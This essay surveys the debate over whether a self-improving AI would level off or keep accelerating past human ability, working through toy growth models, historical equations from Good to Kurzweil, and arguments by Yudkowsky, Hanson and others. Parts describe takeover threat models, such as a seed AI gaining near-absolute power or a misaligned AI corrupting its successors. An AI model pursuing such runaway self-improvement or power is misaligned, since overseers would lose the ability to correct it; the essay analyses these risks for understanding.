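# Would a self-improving AI level off or keep accelerating past human intelligence?

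## What the question is and how the argument runs

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, with or without people taking part. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965. By 2026, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models to help develop the next ones. Researchers disagree about whether the process will fade after a few rounds, level off near human ability or well above it, or keep speeding up.

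An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round makes the next faster or larger, so that ability rises very quickly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far above it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls takeoff fast if it takes days or less, but other writers use "fast" more loosely. A plateau is a level that ability approaches but does not pass. It may lie below, near or far above human ability.

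Some disagreements in this field are about words. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading AI companies count any contribution of AI to improving models, while others require full autonomy. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity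 in finite time.

### One round of the loop

An AI agent, meaning a model that can run software and act on the results, can try to improve a short program that trains a small language model. It edits the code, perhaps changing a setting or the mix of data, then trains for a fixed number of minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has gone up and otherwise restores the old version, then logs the result and tries another change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this routine, and Anthropic runs a version of it on each new model, asking the model to make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions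 that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not measure the speed-up of real training runs.

Nothing described so far is recursive, because the agent that proposes the hundredth change is the same one that proposed the first. The process becomes recursive only when the improved system proposes the changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the test as whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

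*RSI-Env* (2026) reports a small but complete cycle of self-improvement. Researchers let an agent modify both its model and its harness, the software around the model. The original system scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and rose to 85.0% after rewriting its harness. The improved system then continued the research, writing 48 training examples and using them to train a new model. The new model and harness together scored 88.0%. The researchers also found that gains on the target test could come with losses elsewhere.

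The sequence doesn't show whether the first gain contributed to the second. Perhaps the original system could have written the same 48 examples. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a stricter criterion, "recursive gain", which requires the successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a direct comparison of this kind, called the ignition test. Researchers took an agent produced by 50 rounds of self-improvement and the agent that had driven those rounds, and had each run the improvement process afresh. They could not tell which was the better improver, because three runs per agent could establish little more than that the new agent was not obviously worse.

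At an AI company, the self-improvement loop also includes people, agents, automated tests and computing hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself. Ord lists several ways AI can help its successors: better chip designs, faster chip production, a cheaper or more effective main training run, later fine-tuning, and a better harness. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Fortune that a mild form of recursive improvement has been going on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. On the broad reading, it is a whole research organisation, including its staff.

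### Speeding up, stopping, and stopping above the human mark

The question has three parts: whether the self-improvement loop speeds up, where it stops, and whether it stops above human ability. Writers often treat these as one question, and a toy calculation shows why they should not.

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 100 and its first round of self-improvement adds 10. Each later round adds q times what the previous round added. With q = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and ability levels off at 120. With q = 1, every round adds 10. With q = 1.2, each round adds more than the one before.

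| q | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 119.4 | 119.98 | levels off at 120 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 119 | 127.1 | 141.0 | 165.1 | levels off at 200 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 200 | rises steadily |
| 1.2 | 110 | 122 | 136.4 | 174.4 | 359.6 | accelerates |

For any q below 1, the final level is 100 + 10/(1 − q). The formula doesn't include the human level, which has to be set separately. If human ability is 110, the process with q = 0.5 passes it in the second round and stays above it, even though it slows down from the start. If human ability is 150, that process never reaches it, while the process with q = 0.9 passes it in the seventh round and levels off at 200. An accelerating process can also fall short of the human level. If there is a hard limit at 130, the process with q = 1.2 speeds up for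 two rounds, hits the limit in the third and never reaches a human level of 150.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" related to q. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1. In Burtsev's model, more money, staff or chips can produce fast progress while the number stays below 1, so a steep benchmark curve doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. The number can also rise above 1 for a time and fall back as the remaining research gets harder. The toy calculation leaves this out because it holds q fixed. Burtsev assumes a value for human ability rather than deriving it. His scenarios put general human-like competence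 at 0.5, superhuman ability at 0.8 and the capability ceiling at 1, and he calls these values illustrative. Different values would change the answer to whether AI passes human intelligence, even though his equations would stay the same.

Shrinking gains do not always mean a plateau. If ability starts at 100 and successive rounds add 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, it eventually exceeds any level. But it grows so slowly that the first few dozen rounds would look like a plateau. Ability passes 150 in the 83rd round and takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 200.

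"Accelerates" is also ambiguous, because growth can be measured in points or in percentages. A gain of ten points a round is steady in points, but the percentage falls from 10% of 100 in the first round to about 9% of 110 in the second, and Cunningham and colleagues would class it as fizzling out. They count growth as accelerating only if the percentage rate rises with ability while outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. When q = 1.2, growth meets that standard early on, climbing from 10% a round towards 20%, and then settles into ordinary exponential growth. The value of q also describes growth per round, not per year, so if each round takes less time than the one before, steady gains per round become accelerating gains per year.

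### The argument for concern

The case for worry has circulated in many versions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, gives a plain one for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its skeleton is this:

1. AI comes to do AI research as well as people do.
2. Each gain in ability yields enough further gain to keep the rise going.
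3. No ceiling lies near human ability.
4. The rise is fast compared with human decisions.
5. So preparation must come before the rise begins.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, independently of the others, would give all four together about 41%. The word "enough" makes the second premise easier to satisfy, because it does not require q above 1. A loop with q = 0.9 doubles the starting ability before it levels off, which would take it past the human mark if that mark is low enough.

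Researchers have been divided. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of the machine-learning researchers who responded gave an intelligence explosion at least an even chance. The survey defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, because AI has automated most research and development. That definition combines the first two premises with part of the fourth, so the figure cannot show which premises the doubters reject.

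Some people expect AI to take over AI research soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Thickstun, who is sceptical, said that experiments in having models train new models had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthropic concedes that a large gap remains in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well.

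Another, older objection is that no single mind has ever built its superior, and that only a whole civilisation could. Hastings-Woodhouse answers with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played against itself and in days surpassed skills people had built up over generations. The example is weaker than it looks, because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which a program can learn from without help. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI relies on tasks with answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without them. A good deal of research consists of such tasks.

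Most of the technical criticism targets the claim that gains feed further gains strongly enough to keep progress accelerating. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists doubts about the assumed growth, about bottlenecks (inputs that hold progress back however much research labour one adds) and about whether self-improvement is feasible at all. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even machines that can design better machines need not cause an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find or some input may run short. Naam (2026) is also sceptical of this claim in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Anthropic found that as its models wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing,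 the whole project goes only twice as fast.

People who expect a strong feedback loop answer that software can make up for a shortage of hardware, because better algorithms get more ability from the same chips. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one automated researcher can run many copies at once. A large part of the dispute is over how much those copies would achieve while waiting for the same machines to test their ideas.

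Those who worry about self-improving AI argue that human ability is an arbitrary place for progress to stop, since the gap between the dullest and cleverest people may be tiny compared with what is possible. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but it doesn't settle how far a given method can go. Ord thinks self-improvement could stall well short of any ultimate limit, because the training data lack certain kinds of knowledge or because the AI that began the process had some flaw. Anthropic considers a similar future, in which good judgement requires a new idea, and thinks it unlikely.

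Other researchers accept that AI would pass human ability but disagree about how fast. Paul Christiano, whom Hastings-Woodhouse identifies as head of the US government's AI Safety Institute, considers a runaway process possible but thinks a slow ramp is more likely, with AI gradually becoming useful to AI research and people still able to intervene. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites an estimate of less than a year from AI that matches people at AI research to AI that is vastly superhuman. Ord points out that even a levelling curve could bring rapid change. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of progress, a decade of advances would arrive every year. Parliaments and regulators would feel the effects even if this did not count as an explosion in the mathematical sense. Anthropic observes that the wider world will keep its own pace, since no amount of intelligence can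 reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. This limits how fast AI can change daily life, but it also means that the institutions meant to respond will not get any quicker.

The case for preparing in advance, rather than adjusting along the way, depends on what people would lose in a fast rise. Ord argues that if the jumps between models grow larger, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Hastings-Woodhouse fears that developers could cross the threshold without noticing. Some critics object to the argument's structure rather than its premises, calling it a slippery slope from a harmless first step to catastrophe. Others point to who is making the argument. Salvaggio noted in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped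 for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even people who accept the whole argument can disagree about what preparation means. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a verified pause among all the leading developers, and holds that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front.

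## The first arguments and equations, 1965 to 2003

The idea that machines might pass human ability and keep improving is nearly as old as electronic computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would probably soon outstrip people once they began to think. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described a mechanism for this in 1959 and later called it an "intelligence explosion".

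Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about the brain and how it might store meanings and memories. The argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
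4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 is fairly convincing. Suppose the best machine people can build is a far better designer than they are. It should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself, unless no better machine is possible. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and the third, though Ord notes that Good left this repetition implicit.

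The gap is between steps 3 and 4. The toy process that levels off at 120 fits the first three steps, since each machine in it is better than the last. The argument contains no reason why the fifth improvement should be as large as the first. It also leaves out time, so a machine that needs thirty years to design its successor fits the argument as well as one that needs a week.

Good's definition also starts the argument with a machine that already far surpasses every human, so the argument can't show whether AI will get that far. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

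### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career on machine learning, quantified the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years and that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. If AI doubled the research community, the price would halve every two years instead.

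Ord gives a simplified version in which the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. They take two years to double the speed of those computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. After ten doublings, the computers are about 1,000 times faster and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster and two minutes remain. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model is called singular growth.

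Solomonoff's own model also includes people and money. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. A is 0.1733, the value at which x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives:

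dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term drives the result. Once c is large, a community twice the size grows about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff worked out three cases:

| Spending rate R | Years to the infinite point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

A hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinite point by only about 17 years, because falling prices do most of the work.

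To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut that to $100 million by 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinite point would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

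On the software side, Solomonoff called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from one to fifty years to develop. Two well-known programs of the time, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had failed to usefully improve their own methods.

He did not believe in the infinity either, because in science, he wrote, an infinity like this usually means that the equations stop being valid as one approaches it. He instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine a century's discoveries, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year.

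Two assumptions carry the model. One is that research labour alone limits progress. If each doubling also required three months to build new chips, however fast the researchers thought, the computers could double at most four times a year and there would be no infinite point. The other is that doublings never get harder. Some arithmetic on the simplified version shows how much depends on that:

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
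|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, ... | infinitely many in 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, ... | infinitely many in 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, ... | steady doubling |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, ... | slows down |

The conclusion still holds with a fair amount of extra difficulty, but beyond that it fails completely. Ord points out that Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to double in power at regular intervals, has needed growing amounts of both labour and capital. Solomonoff, however, suspected that many minds inside one machine would achieve far more than the same number of separate scientists, because they could share ideas in full detail rather than through speech.

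### A date and a duration

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued, without equations, that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it could create still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which old models of the world stop working, not an infinite quantity. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such system appeared. The system might surprise its own makers, appearing while they adjusted the settings of a program that had never done anything remarkable.

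Vinge supported the date and the duration in different ways. He got the date by extending the trend in computer hardware, and he expected the software to follow after some false starts. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

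Vinge argued for the duration by analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds to bring a similar jump. The analogy makes a faster pace plausible, but it doesn't show that the change would take only a day or a month, since each step could be shorter than the last and still take years. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow.

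Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that Solomonoff's equations do not separate. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it. He suggested that a thousand years of thinking by a dog might not produce one human insight. Solomonoff's model increases the number of researchers and lowers the price of their computing, so it mostly describes weak superhumanity.

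Vinge also described a plateau below human ability. If people never automated the design work behind new hardware, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". He wrote that this would probably look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress.

### How much speed-up is enough

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put Vinge's idea into equations. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. Moravec first assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite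 date, and this remains true if people also contribute at a steady pace. Moravec noticed that this last kind of growth is very slow for a long time and that, near the end, people might mistake it for exponential growth.

Moravec then decided that the first assumption was "surely too optimistic". It suits independent inventions, such as a sorting method that halves the computation and a circuit design that doubles the number of components in a given space, because their effects multiply. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of it takes more computing. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the infinite point would disappear. Progress is merely exponential when speed grows in proportion to knowledge (V = W), but the infinite point still occurs when speed grows as the square of knowledge (V = W²). He tried the square because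 the power of each computer might grow in proportion to knowledge, and so might the number of computers.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to one equation, dx/dt = x^p, where x is ability and p is the growth exponent. If x starts at 1 and p is greater than 1, x becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1), which is 1 when p is 2, 10 when p is 1.1 and 100 when p is 1.01. Lowering p delays this point, but x still becomes infinite in finite time unless p falls to 1 or below.

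Moravec also found growth that falls between the two cases. If dx/dt = x(1 + log x), then x follows a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate itself rises exponentially, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. If the logarithm is squared, it does.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he insisted that growth rates would become enormous but stay finite. He plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His basic model, in which speed is proportional to knowledge, produced only ordinary exponential growth. To match the data, he added spending on computing, which he assumed grew exponentially on its own.

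The acceleration in Kurzweil's 2001 model comes from growing budgets, not from computers helping to improve computers. With flat budgets, his computers improve by a steady percentage forever. The formula he printed was also slightly wrong, because its exponent grows with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential.

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord describes, Kurzweil made acceleration part of the feedback loop by proposing that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W log W. He explained the reasoning again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that knowledge works like a network. When the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so he took that value to grow with the logarithm of the number of users, n. Multiplying by n makes the value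 of the whole network proportional to n log n, rather than n².

Kurzweil accepted Moravec's mathematics, including the result that knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to existing knowledge raised to any power above 1. They disagreed about how much each piece of knowledge increases the usefulness of the rest. If knowledge doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, new knowledge arrives four times as fast in Moravec's squared version and about 2.2 times as fast in Kurzweil's.

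Moravec and Kurzweil also treated the infinity differently. Moravec made simple assumptions and accepted what followed from them. Kurzweil took an infinite answer as evidence against the assumptions, since he could not see how finite matter and energy could hold infinite knowledge. That objection is weaker than it seems, because a double exponential also outgrows any finite world, and Kurzweil himself expected physical limits to matter within a couple of centuries. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few people, if any, who considered literally infinite progress plausible. He argued that a model that reaches infinity can still describe growth well until a factor it leaves out dominates.

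The curve that never reaches infinity in finite time is not the more cautious forecast either. In all three cases in the table below, ability starts at 1 and grows at the same initial rate.

| Rate of growth | Ability at time 1 | At time 5 | At time 9 | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | none |
| x^1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | time 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | 5.6 | about 10^64 | more than 10^3,500 | none |

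The double exponential stays far ahead until the last instant before time 10. Knowing whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite time therefore helps very little in predicting when AI will pass a given level.

In none of these equations does growth level off. Sandberg gives the usual alternative, the logistic equation, in which knowledge X grows at the rate r(K − X)X and K is the most that anyone could know. X grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches K. The early part of this curve looks almost the same as unlimited growth, so decades of Moore's law can't rule out a later plateau. Kurzweil agreed that any single technology follows such a curve, but he expected a new technology to take over each time one levelled off, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Solomonoff had relied on the same pattern in 1985 and conceded that his confidence in technologies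 not yet discovered was only faith based on past performance.

In 1999, Moravec's equations drew a more practical objection in the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*. The programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant had a more fundamental complaint, that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

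## A program that rewrites itself, without a path from known algorithms, 2001 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), considered a single program that works on its own code, whereas Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil wrote equations for a whole society of researchers and computers. He called this program a "seed AI" and defined it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement.

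A chess program that plays itself a million times gets better at chess, but it still learns by the rule its programmers wrote. A seed AI would also improve that rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe this as the difference between doing tasks better and having a greater capacity to improve.

A program can change its own code without being a seed AI. For example, programmers can run an optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, on itself. The new compiler runs faster but produces exactly the same code as before, so repeating the step changes nothing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. Software at the first level, such as a virus that disguises itself, alters its code without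 getting better at anything. Software at the second improves within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Software at the third improves its ability to improve, and Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly reached this level.

The idea of a threshold for this kind of process is older than the term "seed AI". In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. He proposed that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while one above that minimum can make machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complexity precisely, so he could not say where the threshold lay.

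A machine above von Neumann's threshold could still stop improving. J. S. Hall points out that if people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another AI equal to itself, but this doesn't imply that people or AI can improve without limit. Good's 1965 argument has the same gap.

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. He argued that an AI might rapidly pass human ability because it could improve itself, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. If takeoff was fast, AI of roughly human ability would exist only briefly, if at all. He expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent and then develop nanotechnology, the ability to build objects atom by atom, which would give it nearly absolute physical power.

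Yudkowsky also listed the assumptions that a safety engineer should make, which were more extreme than an ordinary forecast. He wrote that the designer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, even though a cautious investor would plan for half of it. Similarly, AI designers should assume that takeoff would last weeks or hours and could begin in a system without general intelligence. Such assumptions can be sensible for design without being probable. Yudkowsky made this distinction, but said he also believed that takeoff would be fast.

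### One missing insight

An incremental path is a series of visible, modest improvements that leads from existing methods to a general, self-improving system. If seed AI is possible, there may be no such path, or none that outsiders can see. A small group might start from the same published algorithms as everyone else, add one idea and end up with a system that improves itself far beyond its rivals. The case for this possibility runs roughly as follows:

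1. General intelligence may need several parts that achieve little until all of them work.
2. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have reached the moon.
3. In a self-improvement loop, a small change can turn gains that die away into gains that grow.
4. So one missing insight could separate an unimpressive program from one that takes off.
5. So the systems that come before it need not look dangerous.

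Whether the first step holds depends on how the parts combine. If each of ten parts adds an equal share of a system's ability, a system with nine already has 90% of its final ability, and observers can see where it is heading. But if the system needs all ten to do anything, it has no ability until the last part is added, and that part will seem responsible for all of it.

Some technologies have improved gradually and others abruptly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives guns as an example of gradual progress. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate, and muskets and rifles came later. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, since a bomb missing one essential part is mostly useless. Powered flight did too, partly because there is little between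 gliding and flying, and partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row.

The essay treats guns as typical, because most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. When many groups compete, one of them usually sells a slightly worse version first. In 2001, few people were trying to build general AI, so a surprise like the Wright brothers' was easier to imagine than it is now, when the largest technology companies are trying.

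### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA, "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, so a machine might become far more powerful once it had the last component. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the comparison and notes that both brains have the same main structures. The human brain is three or four times larger, has a more developed prefrontal cortex and differs somewhat in its wiring, but it has no extra module for engineering.

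The comparison does show that modest changes in a brain can lead to enormous changes in what its owners achieve. This is evidence against the assumption that equal changes in design always bring equal changes in results.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that the change in ability was sudden. People with brains much like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, and even longer before anyone built a rocket. Most of the gap between a chimpanzee's tools and a moon landing arose while the brain stayed roughly the same, as people accumulated knowledge and passed it on. The brain may have crossed a threshold that made this accumulation possible, but much of the later growth still came from many people working over many generations. Using the moon landing as the measure therefore greatly overstates the difference between one human mind and one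 chimpanzee mind.

Evolution also differs from AI development in what it selects for. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that it favoured intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, mainly when intelligence helped in social competition. Abilities that evolution was not selecting for could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once they became useful. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find more of the intermediate ones. Paul Christiano later made this objection part of his case for gradual progress.

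The comparison also doesn't involve recursive self-improvement, since early humans did not redesign their brains. Yudkowsky made this point himself, because he regarded the human case as evidence for a jump that needs no recursion. The comparison therefore can't be evidence that a system past the threshold will keep accelerating.

The difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to AI. The supplement suggests that another three- or fourfold increase in a model's size might be enough, but also that AI may need an entirely different design and a decade of scientific advances. It lists OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and cites an unofficial estimate of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases in four years. The models became much more useful, but none of these increases set off a takeoff.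 A later one still might, but we can't tell which one from the comparison with chimpanzees.

The human thresholds need not apply to AI either. Language and science transformed human life, but language models learned from text that already contained both. Other candidates for the missing piece, listed in the supplement, include long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, and the self-improvement loop itself. Models are useful without good long-term memory, which is evidence against the strictest version of the argument, in which nothing works until every piece is in place. Adding that memory could still produce a large jump.

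### Crossing a threshold

The supplement compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium can turn a reaction that would die out into one that grows, although nothing new happens to any single atom.

The toy process that starts at 100 behaves the same way when q, the ratio of each gain to the last, is close to 1:

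| q | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 500 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 196 | 734 | 1,093 | levels off at 1,100 |
| 1.01 | 205 | 1,805 | about 144,000 | accelerates |

After ten rounds, the two processes are less than 5% apart, a difference that ordinary measurement error might hide. This supports the claim that a system can cross the threshold without earlier systems looking dangerous. But it doesn't support a sudden takeoff, because the process barely above the threshold needs dozens of rounds to pull clearly ahead. A sudden change would require the missing insight to raise q well above 1, or the rounds to be very short. The process below the threshold also reaches eleven times its starting ability, which could be far above the human level.

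Yudkowsky gave a more general version of this argument in 2008. He reasoned that a roughly constant force had driven each kind of progress so far, with evolution improving brains and human brains improving technology. Once an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements, he argued, its progress should either level off quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a very rapid rise. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

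He was right that growth is exactly exponential only under narrow conditions, in both Solomonoff's model and Moravec's. But between a quick end and an explosion, the equations also allow a wide range of cases in which self-improvement speeds up or fades slowly. In Moravec's equation, for example, ability takes a century to become infinite if p is 1.01 and the unit of time is a year.

In Yudkowsky's picture, the loop begins when the AI starts to work on itself. If AI instead gives researchers a little help at first and gradually more, progress speeds up before any system can do the whole job. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that recursion alone is no argument for a jump. Someone who expects a jump must also show that systems just below some level of ability gain almost nothing from trying to improve themselves, while those just above it gain a lot.

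The nuclear comparison doesn't extend to predicting the threshold. Physicists had a theory of chain reactions and could estimate how much uranium they needed before they built a reactor. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so, the supplement argues, people can't look at a modern AI and tell how close it is to a threshold. That is a good reason not to treat unimpressive systems as proof of safety, but it also means nobody can conclude that the threshold is near or that only one insight is missing.

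### Hanson's thousands of small insights

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the subject with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed mainly about whether one project could gain a large lead over the rest of the world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools had always helped to improve other tools, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and no more than three in all of history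 had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968, they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had foreseen how important computers would be and what many of the tools would look like.

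But Engelbart's team did not take over any industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, arguing that most tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights" that accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

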